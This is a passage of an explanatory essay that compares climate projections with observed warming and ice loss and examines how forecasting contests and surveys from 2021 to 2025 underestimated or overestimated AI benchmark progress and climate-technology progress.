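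The most likely cause is cleaner air. Burning coal and heavy fuel oil releases sulphur dioxide, which forms particles that reflect sunlight and offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases. As countries cut this pollution, the offset shrinks and temperatures rise faster. Foster and Rahmstorf cite one estimate that forcing rose by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade in the 2000s and by 0.6 in the 2010s. If the warming rate increased in proportion, 0.2°C per decade would become 0.3°C, close to what the models show. The size of the particles' effect is still uncertain, and the modellers' scenarios omitted some recent changes, such as the shipping industry's switch to cleaner fuel.

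The next two years will probably make the projections look worse. In *State of the climate*, Hausfather (2026) reported in November that an El Niño had already broken the daily record in the part of the Pacific where scientists track it. He expected 2026 to end about 1.52°C above pre-industrial levels, with a 67% chance of being the hottest year so far, and 2027 to reach about 1.7°C. A trend that ends at a peak in 2027 will overstate the underlying rate, just as trends that began at the 1998 peak understated it.

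### How typical the low cases are

Some early projections of global temperature were too high, mostly because of their scenarios, and later ones have been close to observed temperatures, so the projections as a group are not biased low. The latest projections would have been too high if the IPCC had simply averaged the CMIP6 models, because some of those models predict too much warming.

Since the projected warming was about right, the errors in sea ice and sea level lay mainly in projecting how ice responds to warming, which scientists understood less well than the warming itself. In the 2007 models, sea ice shrank too slowly, and the 2007 report left faster ice flow out of its sea level total. Sea ice and sea level are a reasonable guide to other quantities that depend on poorly understood processes, such as carbon from thawing permafrost, but a poor guide to climate projections in general.

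The temperature record is also a problem for the least-drama hypothesis. Global temperature is the most prominent number in climate science, so scientists who feared looking alarmist should have been especially cautious when projecting it. Brysse and colleagues could answer that temperature projections come from models and leave little room for judgement, whereas scientists had to decide how to treat the ice sheets. That answer is fair for the reports up to 2007, but the sixth report used expert judgement to lower its temperature projections. If warming continues at 0.35°C per decade after the El Niño has passed, that decision will start to look too cautious, but at 0.27°C it looks about right.

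## The 2021 Hypermind contest on AI benchmarks

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores can be tested within a year or two, while climate projections can take decades. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict progress on four benchmarks. He recruited the forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. For each benchmark, they gave a probability distribution over the state-of-the-art score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

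Between 60 and 70 people took part. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize fund covering all four dates, so the average payout per participant was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per question. Prizes were larger for the later dates.

The forecasts did not look cautious at the time. The best system solved 6.9% of MATH, and the forecasters' median for June 2025 was 52%. Steinhardt was surprised, and wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. MATH is hard for people too. According to Planned Obsolescence, computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% when the benchmark's creators tested them. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do.

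### The results of June 2022

Progress was faster than forecast on three of the four benchmarks and slower on the fourth.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
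| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The directions of the errors alone are weak evidence of bias, because four independent, unbiased forecasts would include three or more that were too low 31% of the time. The sizes of the errors are stronger evidence. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, and a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of four independent questions that way only about 5% of the time. Planned Obsolescence adds that the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

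The MMLU record passed the forecast months early. DeepMind's language model Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, and the company's Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but scored higher because DeepMind had trained it more thoroughly for its size. The MATH record barely changed until the last day.

### How Minerva raised the MATH record

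On 30 June 2022 Google published the 50.3% result for Minerva, which it had trained for mathematics and science. A few weeks later, *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* examined the reasons for the jump (Steinhardt, 2022).

Google started from PaLM, a general language model it had presented that April, and continued training it on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The extra text was only about 5% as large as PaLM's original training data, but it included formulas, which had often been removed from earlier collections of web text.

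Minerva also used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user shows a model a few problems with worked solutions and the model then produces intermediate steps before it answers. This method had raised PaLM's score by about 40 points on GSM8K, an easier set of mathematical word problems.

Finally, Google used majority voting, which meant having Minerva attempt each problem many times and taking its most frequent answer. This helps because correct working usually leads to the same answer, while wrong working can lead to many different ones. Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. One attempt will usually fail, but over a few hundred attempts the right answer will almost certainly be the most common.

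Voting added almost 17 points to Minerva's score. Without it, the model would have scored about 33%, still more than two and a half times the forecast. Model size mattered less, with the full 540-billion-parameter version scoring 7 points higher than a 62-billion-parameter version.

Forecasters in 2021 could hardly have listed these methods. The MATH scores available to them came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without chain-of-thought prompting or voting. Chain-of-thought prompting came into serious use only with PaLM, more than six months after the contest closed. MATH's creators had written that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms. This was a projection rather than a forecast, since it assumed methods would stay the same.

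Forecasters could have allowed for new methods without naming any. On LAMBADA, a language benchmark, the top score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. A few cases like that would have justified giving a similar jump on MATH a probability of several percent. But LAMBADA is an example chosen with hindsight, and a fair sample would also include benchmarks on which scores barely moved.

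### One day earlier

Google published the Minerva result on the forecasts' target date, and Steinhardt was told this was a coincidence. If the target date had been 29 June, when the record was still about 7%, the MATH forecast would have been almost six points too high, and the forecasts would have been too low on two of the four benchmarks and too high on the other two.

The best system already scored 6.9%, and a record can't fall, so a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. If progress comes in rare jumps, a forecaster whose errors average zero will be slightly too high most of the time and far too low occasionally. The 37.6-point miss is therefore weaker evidence of bias than its size suggests. The low probability that the forecasters gave to a jump of this kind is stronger evidence.

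The later target dates are a better guide to the direction of the error, because a one-day delay would not have changed those results.

| Target date | MATH forecast made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% (about 7% a day earlier) |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The last figure comes from a separate question on the forecasting site Metaculus. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked what the record would be at the start of 2025, and the answer was 94.8%. Someone who had helped collect the human scores on MATH explained that this question excluded systems using calculators or scripts, as many mathematics competitions do. The restriction mattered because GPT-4 had reached 84.3% by August 2023 with a tool that let it run code.

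Metaculus users also made forecasts for the same yearly dates as the contest. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed on 29 June 2025 and was still unresolved that October. But the lower bounds in the table already show that the 2021 forecasts were at least 38 points too low for 2024 and 42 points too low for 2025.

Moving the first deadline by a day would therefore have changed one result, but the forecast as a whole would still have been too low. But the four dates amount to little more than one test, because Minerva's score alone exceeded the forecasts for 2023 and 2024 and came within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early.

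### The second round

Until 14 August 2022, Hypermind accepted new forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt thought most people, himself included, had underestimated progress, so this time he published his own forecasts in advance. Metaculus users answered the same questions.

| Median forecast in July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
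| Metaculus | 74% | about 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

After Minerva, Hypermind's forecasters raised their median for MATH from 21% to 64.1%. That was still 5.5 points too low, but the result fell within their range. On MMLU, their median was almost 14 points too low, and the result was again far outside their distribution. Steinhardt and the Metaculus users came closer on both benchmarks. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself, with Hypermind well behind.

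Steinhardt had noticed in July that Hypermind's median MMLU forecast for a year later was below what researchers could have reached by combining existing methods. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but it scored only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva scored 75.0%. Those subjects make up 19 of the benchmark's 57 tasks, so a system with the strengths of both would improve on Chinchilla's overall score by 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, and reach 74.2%. That October, Google's Flan-PaLM scored 75.2%.

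Whether the MATH forecast was too high or too low again depended on a rule. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper about a further-trained version of GPT-4, reported the record of 69.6%. It also reported a score of around 80%, using a better method than majority voting to choose among answers, but that score didn't count because the researchers had trained on test problems, which the question's rules banned. If it had counted, Steinhardt's forecast would have been too low, with the outcome at roughly his 70th percentile instead of the 41st. Steinhardt also judged unclear cases, an arrangement he called "perhaps a bit sketchy", but this ban was already in the rules.

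Metaculus users kept updating their forecasts as the date approached. Their last median for MATH was 76.3%, and the result fell just below the middle half of their distribution. For MMLU, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* gives a last median of 86.6%, which was almost exactly right, but GPT-4's result may already have been public by then. Late forecasts like these test whether people follow the news, which is much easier than predicting a year ahead.

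Metaculus users had no clear history of underestimating AI either. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the site, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that users had predicted faster progress than occurred. Those questions covered far more than mathematics and exam benchmarks, so the two language-model benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest may have been unusual.

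### What Steinhardt counted and what he missed

*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* explains the reasoning behind its forecasts. Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour on them and estimated the MATH score in several ways.

Steinhardt's group first looked at what researchers could still improve in Minerva. When the version with 62 billion parameters made 256 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt was correct for 68% or more of the problems, but majority voting picked the right answer for only about 43%. A better way of choosing among the attempts could therefore add as much as 25 percentage points. The group also estimated that calculation errors accounted for about 30% of Minerva's mistakes, or 15 points, and would probably be easy to fix. Overall, Steinhardt expected a gain of 21 points if Google or another large organisation made a serious effort.

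He then calculated that the record on MATH had risen by roughly 2.9 points a month since March 2021, a pace that would take it to 85% in another year. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early gain, so he guessed that MATH would advance at 60% of its earlier pace, which gave 71%.

Steinhardt also allowed for the chance that nobody would make much progress. He counted six leading language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear independently at a steady rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He guessed a rate of 1.1 a year for major papers on mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two were unrelated, the chance of seeing neither in a year would be about 6%. He used 12%, because a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other, and because a new model's developers might not test it on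 MATH.

He combined these by judgement into a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% because Metaculus stood at 74%. He also listed his record of underestimating progress as a reason to go higher. The forecast was close, and *AI forecasting two years in* checks whether it was close for the right reasons.

| Source of improvement on MATH | Steinhardt's estimate in 2022 (points) | His estimate afterwards (points) |
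|---|---|---|
| Better method than majority voting | 8, up to 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Better-trained base model | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | not considered | 2 |

The last column is partly guesswork, because OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4. Its entries add up to 18 points, while the record rose by 19.3.

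Steinhardt attributes the largest gain to a step that OpenAI did not intend as an improvement. The researchers had GPT-4 solve practice problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer and trained the model on them so that it would set out its steps in a consistent format. A similar technique had raised another model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82%, so Steinhardt thinks this step also improved GPT-4's reasoning. He had considered that step-by-step reasoning might improve, but was mostly thinking of better prompts.

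He had discounted larger and better-trained models because they were expensive and might not appear within the year. GPT-4 was probably both larger and better trained. He overlooked that developers usually train larger models on more data, and that a new system can be worse in some respects than the one it replaces. OpenAI trained GPT-4 further on 1.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematics, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

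His total was more accurate than the individual estimates behind it, much as in the IPCC's 1996 sea level projection. He overestimated the gains from answer selection and extra mathematical training, and underestimated those from model size and step-by-step reasoning. But putting a number on each uncertain improvement kept him from leaving it out of his total, as the IPCC did in 2007 with a further speed-up in ice flow.

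Steinhardt's MMLU forecast also benefited from a questionable step. The record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and three quarters of that pace would add 10.8 points in a year. He added this to 74.2%, the score expected of the combined system that nobody had built yet, and got 85%. Adding it to the actual record of 67.5% gives only 78.3%. Past progress presumably included gains from combining earlier advances, so he may have counted some of the improvement twice. His final median of 82% was closer to the result than 78.3% would have been.

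He was right that general improvements would matter most for MMLU. GPT-4 set the record without chain-of-thought prompting or a system for looking up facts, and most of the gain came from scale. He had given a 65% chance that someone would combine the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva, and a 20% chance that a look-up system would help. Looking back at both benchmarks, he concluded that forecasters should include an "other" category, because his list had missed one important source of progress.

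### Poor tools and small prizes

The Hypermind forecasts were low in both rounds, perhaps partly because of the contest itself. An average of $20 per question buys very little research. Steinhardt later said that the forecasters did not seem especially good at AI questions, or perhaps weren't trying hard enough. Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, but others who knew the contest have objected to the label because the pay was poor.

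Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record, asked in his notes on MMLU why the maximum was so low. He later estimated a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. The limit mattered less on MATH, where he had not used all the available width. He thought it 90% likely that the MATH result of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even with a better tool.

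A cap on the width of a forecast distribution mainly causes overconfidence, so it explains results outside the range better than it explains a low median. But it could have lowered the MATH median a little, because the record could not fall below 6.9%, and a forecaster who wanted a wider distribution could only have extended it upwards.

In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, a contest participant made another suggestion, that Hypermind may have anchored poorly informed forecasters to a low number by showing the current score next to the question. That would explain forecasts that were too low, but it fits badly with the robustness benchmark, on which forecasters expected more progress than occurred. The same participant wondered whether Hypermind's 2023 figures included old forecasts that nobody had updated. Such forecasts could have held down the MMLU median, but they can't have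 had much influence on the MATH median, which had tripled.

Specialists don't seem to have predicted AI progress better than the Hypermind forecasters in 2021. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and he believed that most machine learning researchers expected even less. This was only his impression, because hardly any of them had registered forecasts. In a mid-2022 survey described in Planned Obsolescence, machine learning experts expected it to be years before AI systems could write an essay for a high school history class. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months. But Steinhardt softened his view of experts in 2023, after some had made good formal forecasts. He suspected that he had been comparing paid forecasts with experts' hallway remarks.

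The best answer to the complaints about pay and tools is a separate forecast that Steinhardt bought for about $2,500. He chose the forecasting group Samotsvety for its good record and its interest in AI. Its members entered their forecast in Elicit, a tool that put no limit on the distribution. They thought there was roughly a 1 in 4 chance that the MATH record would be higher than 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached that score in 2022.

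A result at the 75th percentile would have been unremarkable in 2026, but this one came in 2022. Samotsvety did not forecast 2022 separately, but its members must have considered 50.3% much less likely for that year than for 2026, since the record score can't go down. By January 2025 the record was 94.8%, so their forecast for 2026 was also too low. Better pay and an unrestricted tool did not prevent the error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that MATH and MMLU scores also exceeded expectations in a larger tournament held in 2022.

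## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its main subject was the risk that nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI or other dangers would kill much of humanity by 2100. The organisers also asked many shorter-term questions, partly to learn whether people who forecast the near future accurately tend to hold particular views about the distant future. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had resolved, including some about AI and some about climate technology.

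### Four months of argument

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who had earned the title in earlier tournaments on subjects such as foreign elections and the price of gold. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or extreme risks in general. Accounts differ on which group had 80 members and which had 89.

Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, describes the tournament's four stages in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants also had to explain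 their reasoning, and they wrote more than 5 million words.

The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Forecasts about distant years such as 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for those questions the organisers asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who did this well. This was unnecessary for the benchmark questions about 2024.

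Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). But it had 59 questions, many of them posed for several dates, which is presumably why the Institute later counted 172. Someone who spent 40 hours and answered 40 questions had an hour for each, including reading and arguing. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the persuasion effort was spread too thinly.

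The expert group included few AI specialists. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that nine AI experts answered one question about when advanced AI would arrive, and only five answered another. McCluskey, who saw only part of the tournament, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

The experts were also an unusual sample. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cite figures from the original report: 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and about 42% of experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many effective altruists worry about powerful AI, so these experts may have been more likely than most to expect fast progress.

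### Results on the AI questions

Three questions asked for the best score on a benchmark. Two of these benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, and the other was QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. A further question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the best secondary-school mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group gave to what happened:

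| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | Score well above expectations |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Score well above expectations |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | Score above expectations |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Gold-level performance in July 2025 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The superforecasters thought AI's chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 was about 1 in 43, and the experts put it at about 1 in 12.

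For the benchmarks, the figures are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved, since the probability of any exact score, such as 87.4%, is close to zero. On that reading, the MATH result was at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' distribution and the 79th of the experts'. The experts' median for MATH was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, so the record must have been between the two. The MMLU record was at least 86.4%, the score GPT-4 had reached in 2023.

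Events with a probability of 9.3% should happen about one time in eleven, so a forecast of 9.3% is not in itself a mistake. Over many questions, though, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average 50%. On the three benchmarks, the superforecasters' figures averaged 12% and the experts' averaged 30%. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would average 12% or lower less than 1% of the time, and 30% or lower about 12% of the time.

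The questions were not independent, since a better language model tends to score higher on all three benchmarks. If the three results always moved together, averages this low would occur 12% and 30% of the time. MATH and MMLU were also in the Hypermind contest, so the tournament partly tested new forecasters on the same events. The Olympiad result adds more new evidence, because it came two years after GPT-4 and the Olympiad sets new problems every year.

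In 2023, Steinhardt suspected that the superforecasters underpredicted progress and that the experts' ranges were too narrow at the top. The scoring supports him on the superforecasters. The experts' forecasts were also low, but all three benchmark results fell well within their ranges.

### The forecasts made before Minerva

The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH show how much one result can matter. These forecasts did not account for Minerva, which had already scored within five points of their 95th percentile for 2024, 55%.

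The forecast was less conservative than it looks, because its limit of 55% allowed for an eightfold increase over the old record of 6.9%. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher than the superforecasters', but Steinhardt pointed out that the experts may have heard about Minerva before forecasting. If so, the early gap between the groups came from knowledge of that result and is weak evidence that the experts understood AI better.

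But missing the news explains only part of the error. By October the superforecasters had raised their MATH forecasts sharply, and at least one participant had cited the Hypermind result as a warning against underestimating progress. They still gave the eventual score a probability of only 9.3%. They had accounted for Minerva's result but had not allowed enough for further jumps of the same kind.

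### Why participants expected slow progress

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes many of them. The passages mostly concern the arrival of general AI, its risks and the cost of training, rather than benchmark scores, but they show what participants expected of the field.

Many participants thought that people who predict rapid AI progress have usually been wrong. One team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism", and others mentioned failed predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. McCluskey recalls that many superforecasters suspected the latest advances were the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Sceptics also reminded him that technologies such as the internet had affected economic growth less than people predicted.

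Asking how often similar predictions have come true is a sensible way to start, and superforecasters are known for it, but it is hard to choose which predictions count as similar. Seventy years of premature claims about human-level AI are a reason to doubt the next such claim. They are much less useful for predicting a benchmark score two years ahead, where the better comparison is how quickly scores on other benchmarks had risen. One team also cited an argument that Metaculus users were too optimistic about technology, apparently the inconclusive 2021 analysis of resolved AI questions.

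Other participants expected AI developers to run into obstacles, arguing that deep learning might be a dead end or that developers would run short of training data. One team compared AI to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem takes about 10% of the work. It also warned that early growth on an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so nobody can tell from the trend alone when it will flatten. That is true, but it also means nobody can tell from the trend that the flattening is near.

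The spending forecasts show the effect of expecting a trend to end soon. One team extended an earlier trend and found that the largest training run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. It concluded that the trend could not last, because the biggest companies could not afford that much. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports median forecasts for 2024 of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten noted a leaked estimate that GPT-4 had cost $63 million to train, which was already above both medians.

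The team was right that spending could not keep growing fast enough to reach $200 billion in 2024. But that sum is more than 5,000 times the superforecasters' median, so the argument did not rule out spending far above their forecast. For later decades, the superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while the research group Epoch AI used a range of 34% to 91%. Spending doubles in just over six and a half years at 11% annual growth, and in less than two and a half at 34%. Epoch AI drew on research that appeared after the tournament, so the comparison is a little unfair to the participants.

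Some participants recognized that their forecasts might be too low. The teams noted in their summaries that researchers had recently been reaching milestones faster than expected, and one team admitted that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. On the date of advanced AI, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates fell by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. A reader who saw only the superforecasters' final estimates might mistake their agreement for evidence that the date is known.

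None of these reasons clearly involves a reluctance to sound alarming. The original report also found that the participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to the shorter-run questions, although they disagreed widely about extinction. If fear of alarming conclusions had held the benchmark forecasts down, the least worried participants would probably have given much lower forecasts than the most worried.

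### Hydrogen and carbon capture

On climate technology, participants made the opposite error and predicted too much progress. Green hydrogen is hydrogen that producers make with renewable electricity, usually by splitting water. Direct air capture removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. The Institute compared the median forecasts for 2024 with what happened:

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
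|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost two thirds more than the superforecasters expected and more than twice what the experts expected. The carbon capture forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60, although the industry was tiny in absolute terms either way.

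The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the difference in accuracy between the two groups was small and not statistically significant. The experts' better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology. Alternatively, since different specialists answered the questions in each field, the AI experts may have known their field while the climate experts misjudged theirs.

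Forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in the tools for limiting warming, so they did not underestimate every kind of technological change. The climate forecasts erred on the reassuring side, and so did the AI forecasts for anyone who regards rapid AI progress as dangerous. The least-drama hypothesis would predict this combination if it applied to forecasters.

But the two kinds of technology also differ in how quickly they can change. A company can publish a new language model and raise a record by 40 points in a day, as Google did with Minerva. Capturing more carbon dioxide requires someone to pay for a plant and build it. A forecaster who expected steady progress everywhere would predict too little progress in AI and too much in carbon capture, even if they didn't care whether either result was alarming.

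### Losing to two simple rules

The Institute also compared participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts beat neither rule, although they easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

The Institute gives two reasons. Many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly, so existing trends continued.

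When events are unlikely, a rule that always predicts no change will often outscore even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Suppose ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. The forecaster gives each one 5%, and the rule gives each one 0%. Under the quadratic scoring described earlier, the forecaster loses 0.0025 on each event that does not happen, and the rule loses nothing. There is about a 60% chance that none of them happens, in which case the rule scores better. If any do, the rule loses a full point on each and the forecaster scores better overall. A few years without such events therefore provide little evidence that the forecasters' probabilities were wrong.

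The forecasters' errors are harder to excuse for quantities that change slowly. Participants expected carbon capture to grow, so the amount in 2022 was presumably below their forecast of 0.32 million tonnes, and repeating it would have been more accurate than the superforecasters' median. They also expected the price of hydrogen to fall to $4.50. A forecast of no change would have been closer unless hydrogen already cost more than $10.50.

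Individuals also make errors unrelated to the group's shared beliefs, and some of these cancel out when forecasts are combined. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI questions. For MATH, it would have given a forecast of about 7% before Minerva and 50.3% after. For MMLU, it would have given 67.5% in the summer of 2022, or 75.2% by late October, after Flan-PaLM raised the record. It would also have given no Olympiad gold. Most participants' forecasts were low, but well above the no-change forecasts.

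A forecast made by extrapolating a trend depends on when the trend is measured. The MATH record had barely moved between March 2021 and 29 June 2022, so extrapolating it then would have given a score of about 7% in 2024. A new record the next day raised the average gain since March 2021 to 2.9 points a month, a rate that would take the score past 100% by the end of 2023. For MMLU, the pace of 1.2 points a month that Steinhardt had calculated would have led to about 96% by mid-2024. Neither of these faster trends could have continued for long, since no score can exceed 100%, but they would at least have pushed the superforecasters' estimates in the right direction.

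No AI system had won a medal at the Olympiad, so forecasters had no trend to extrapolate. They could have looked at progress on easier mathematics problems, but would then have had to judge how much harder the Olympiad was.

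## Forecasts of AI progress made since late 2024

The 2022 tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By late 2024, forecasters had seen two more years of rapid progress, and many knew how far earlier forecasts of MATH scores had fallen short. Some forecasts made since then were still much too low, but others were close, and a few well-known ones were too high.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

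AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations of AI developments, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, according to Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. A year later, the research group Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | Signed error |
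|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | +$14.4bn |
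| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | −1.4 |

RE-Bench scores are scaled so that the starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. Scores on the other four benchmarks are the share of tasks solved.

Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast. By chance, at least four of five would be above it 19% of the time. Two of the four were so close to the median that their direction means little. The largest miss, 20 points on Cybench, was about half the size of the MATH miss in 2022.

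Some of the results are less reliable than the table suggests. The RE-Bench score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and newer, untested models might have scored higher. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3%, and its later correction doubled the forecasters' error. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts and the result refer to somewhat different tests.

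The survey itself caused part of the error in the Cybench forecasts. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had added those ten points to their forecasts, the error would have halved. Some respondents also expected AI companies to withhold high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the reported record jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. Combining the two groups offset their errors and gave a forecast of 40%. As with Minerva, the earlier forecasters had not allowed enough for a sudden jump, but this time those who forecast after it slightly overreacted.

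Respondents were furthest off on revenue. They started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold, while many respondents had written of doubling or tripling.

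The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models could be. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened. If the questions were independent, the respondents' forecasts imply a probability of about 12% for that outcome. The weapons result is debatable because OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave that question unresolved.

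### How much depends on who answered

AI Digest recruited most respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

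People with these expectations are likely to forecast high benchmark scores, and in 2025 that happened to be about right. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that forecasters in general had stopped underestimating AI progress. A different group might have answered the same questions with much lower numbers.

Within the survey, however, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 generally gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest and scored slightly worse, though the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Very few respondents expected human-level machines after 2040, so the comparison leaves out real sceptics.

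Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, came third. She overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3 was announced. Yet she expected revenue of only about $17 billion. Her forecasts, like the typical respondent's, were too high on some measures and too low on others.

The AI Digest survey's questions were also easier because they looked only about a year ahead, whereas the 2021 contest asked for scores up to four years ahead. In Hypermind's second round, which also looked about a year ahead, the median forecasts were too low by 5.5 points on MATH and 14 on MMLU. Forecasts for the four percentage benchmarks in the AI Digest survey were only slightly better, at 6.5 points too low on average.

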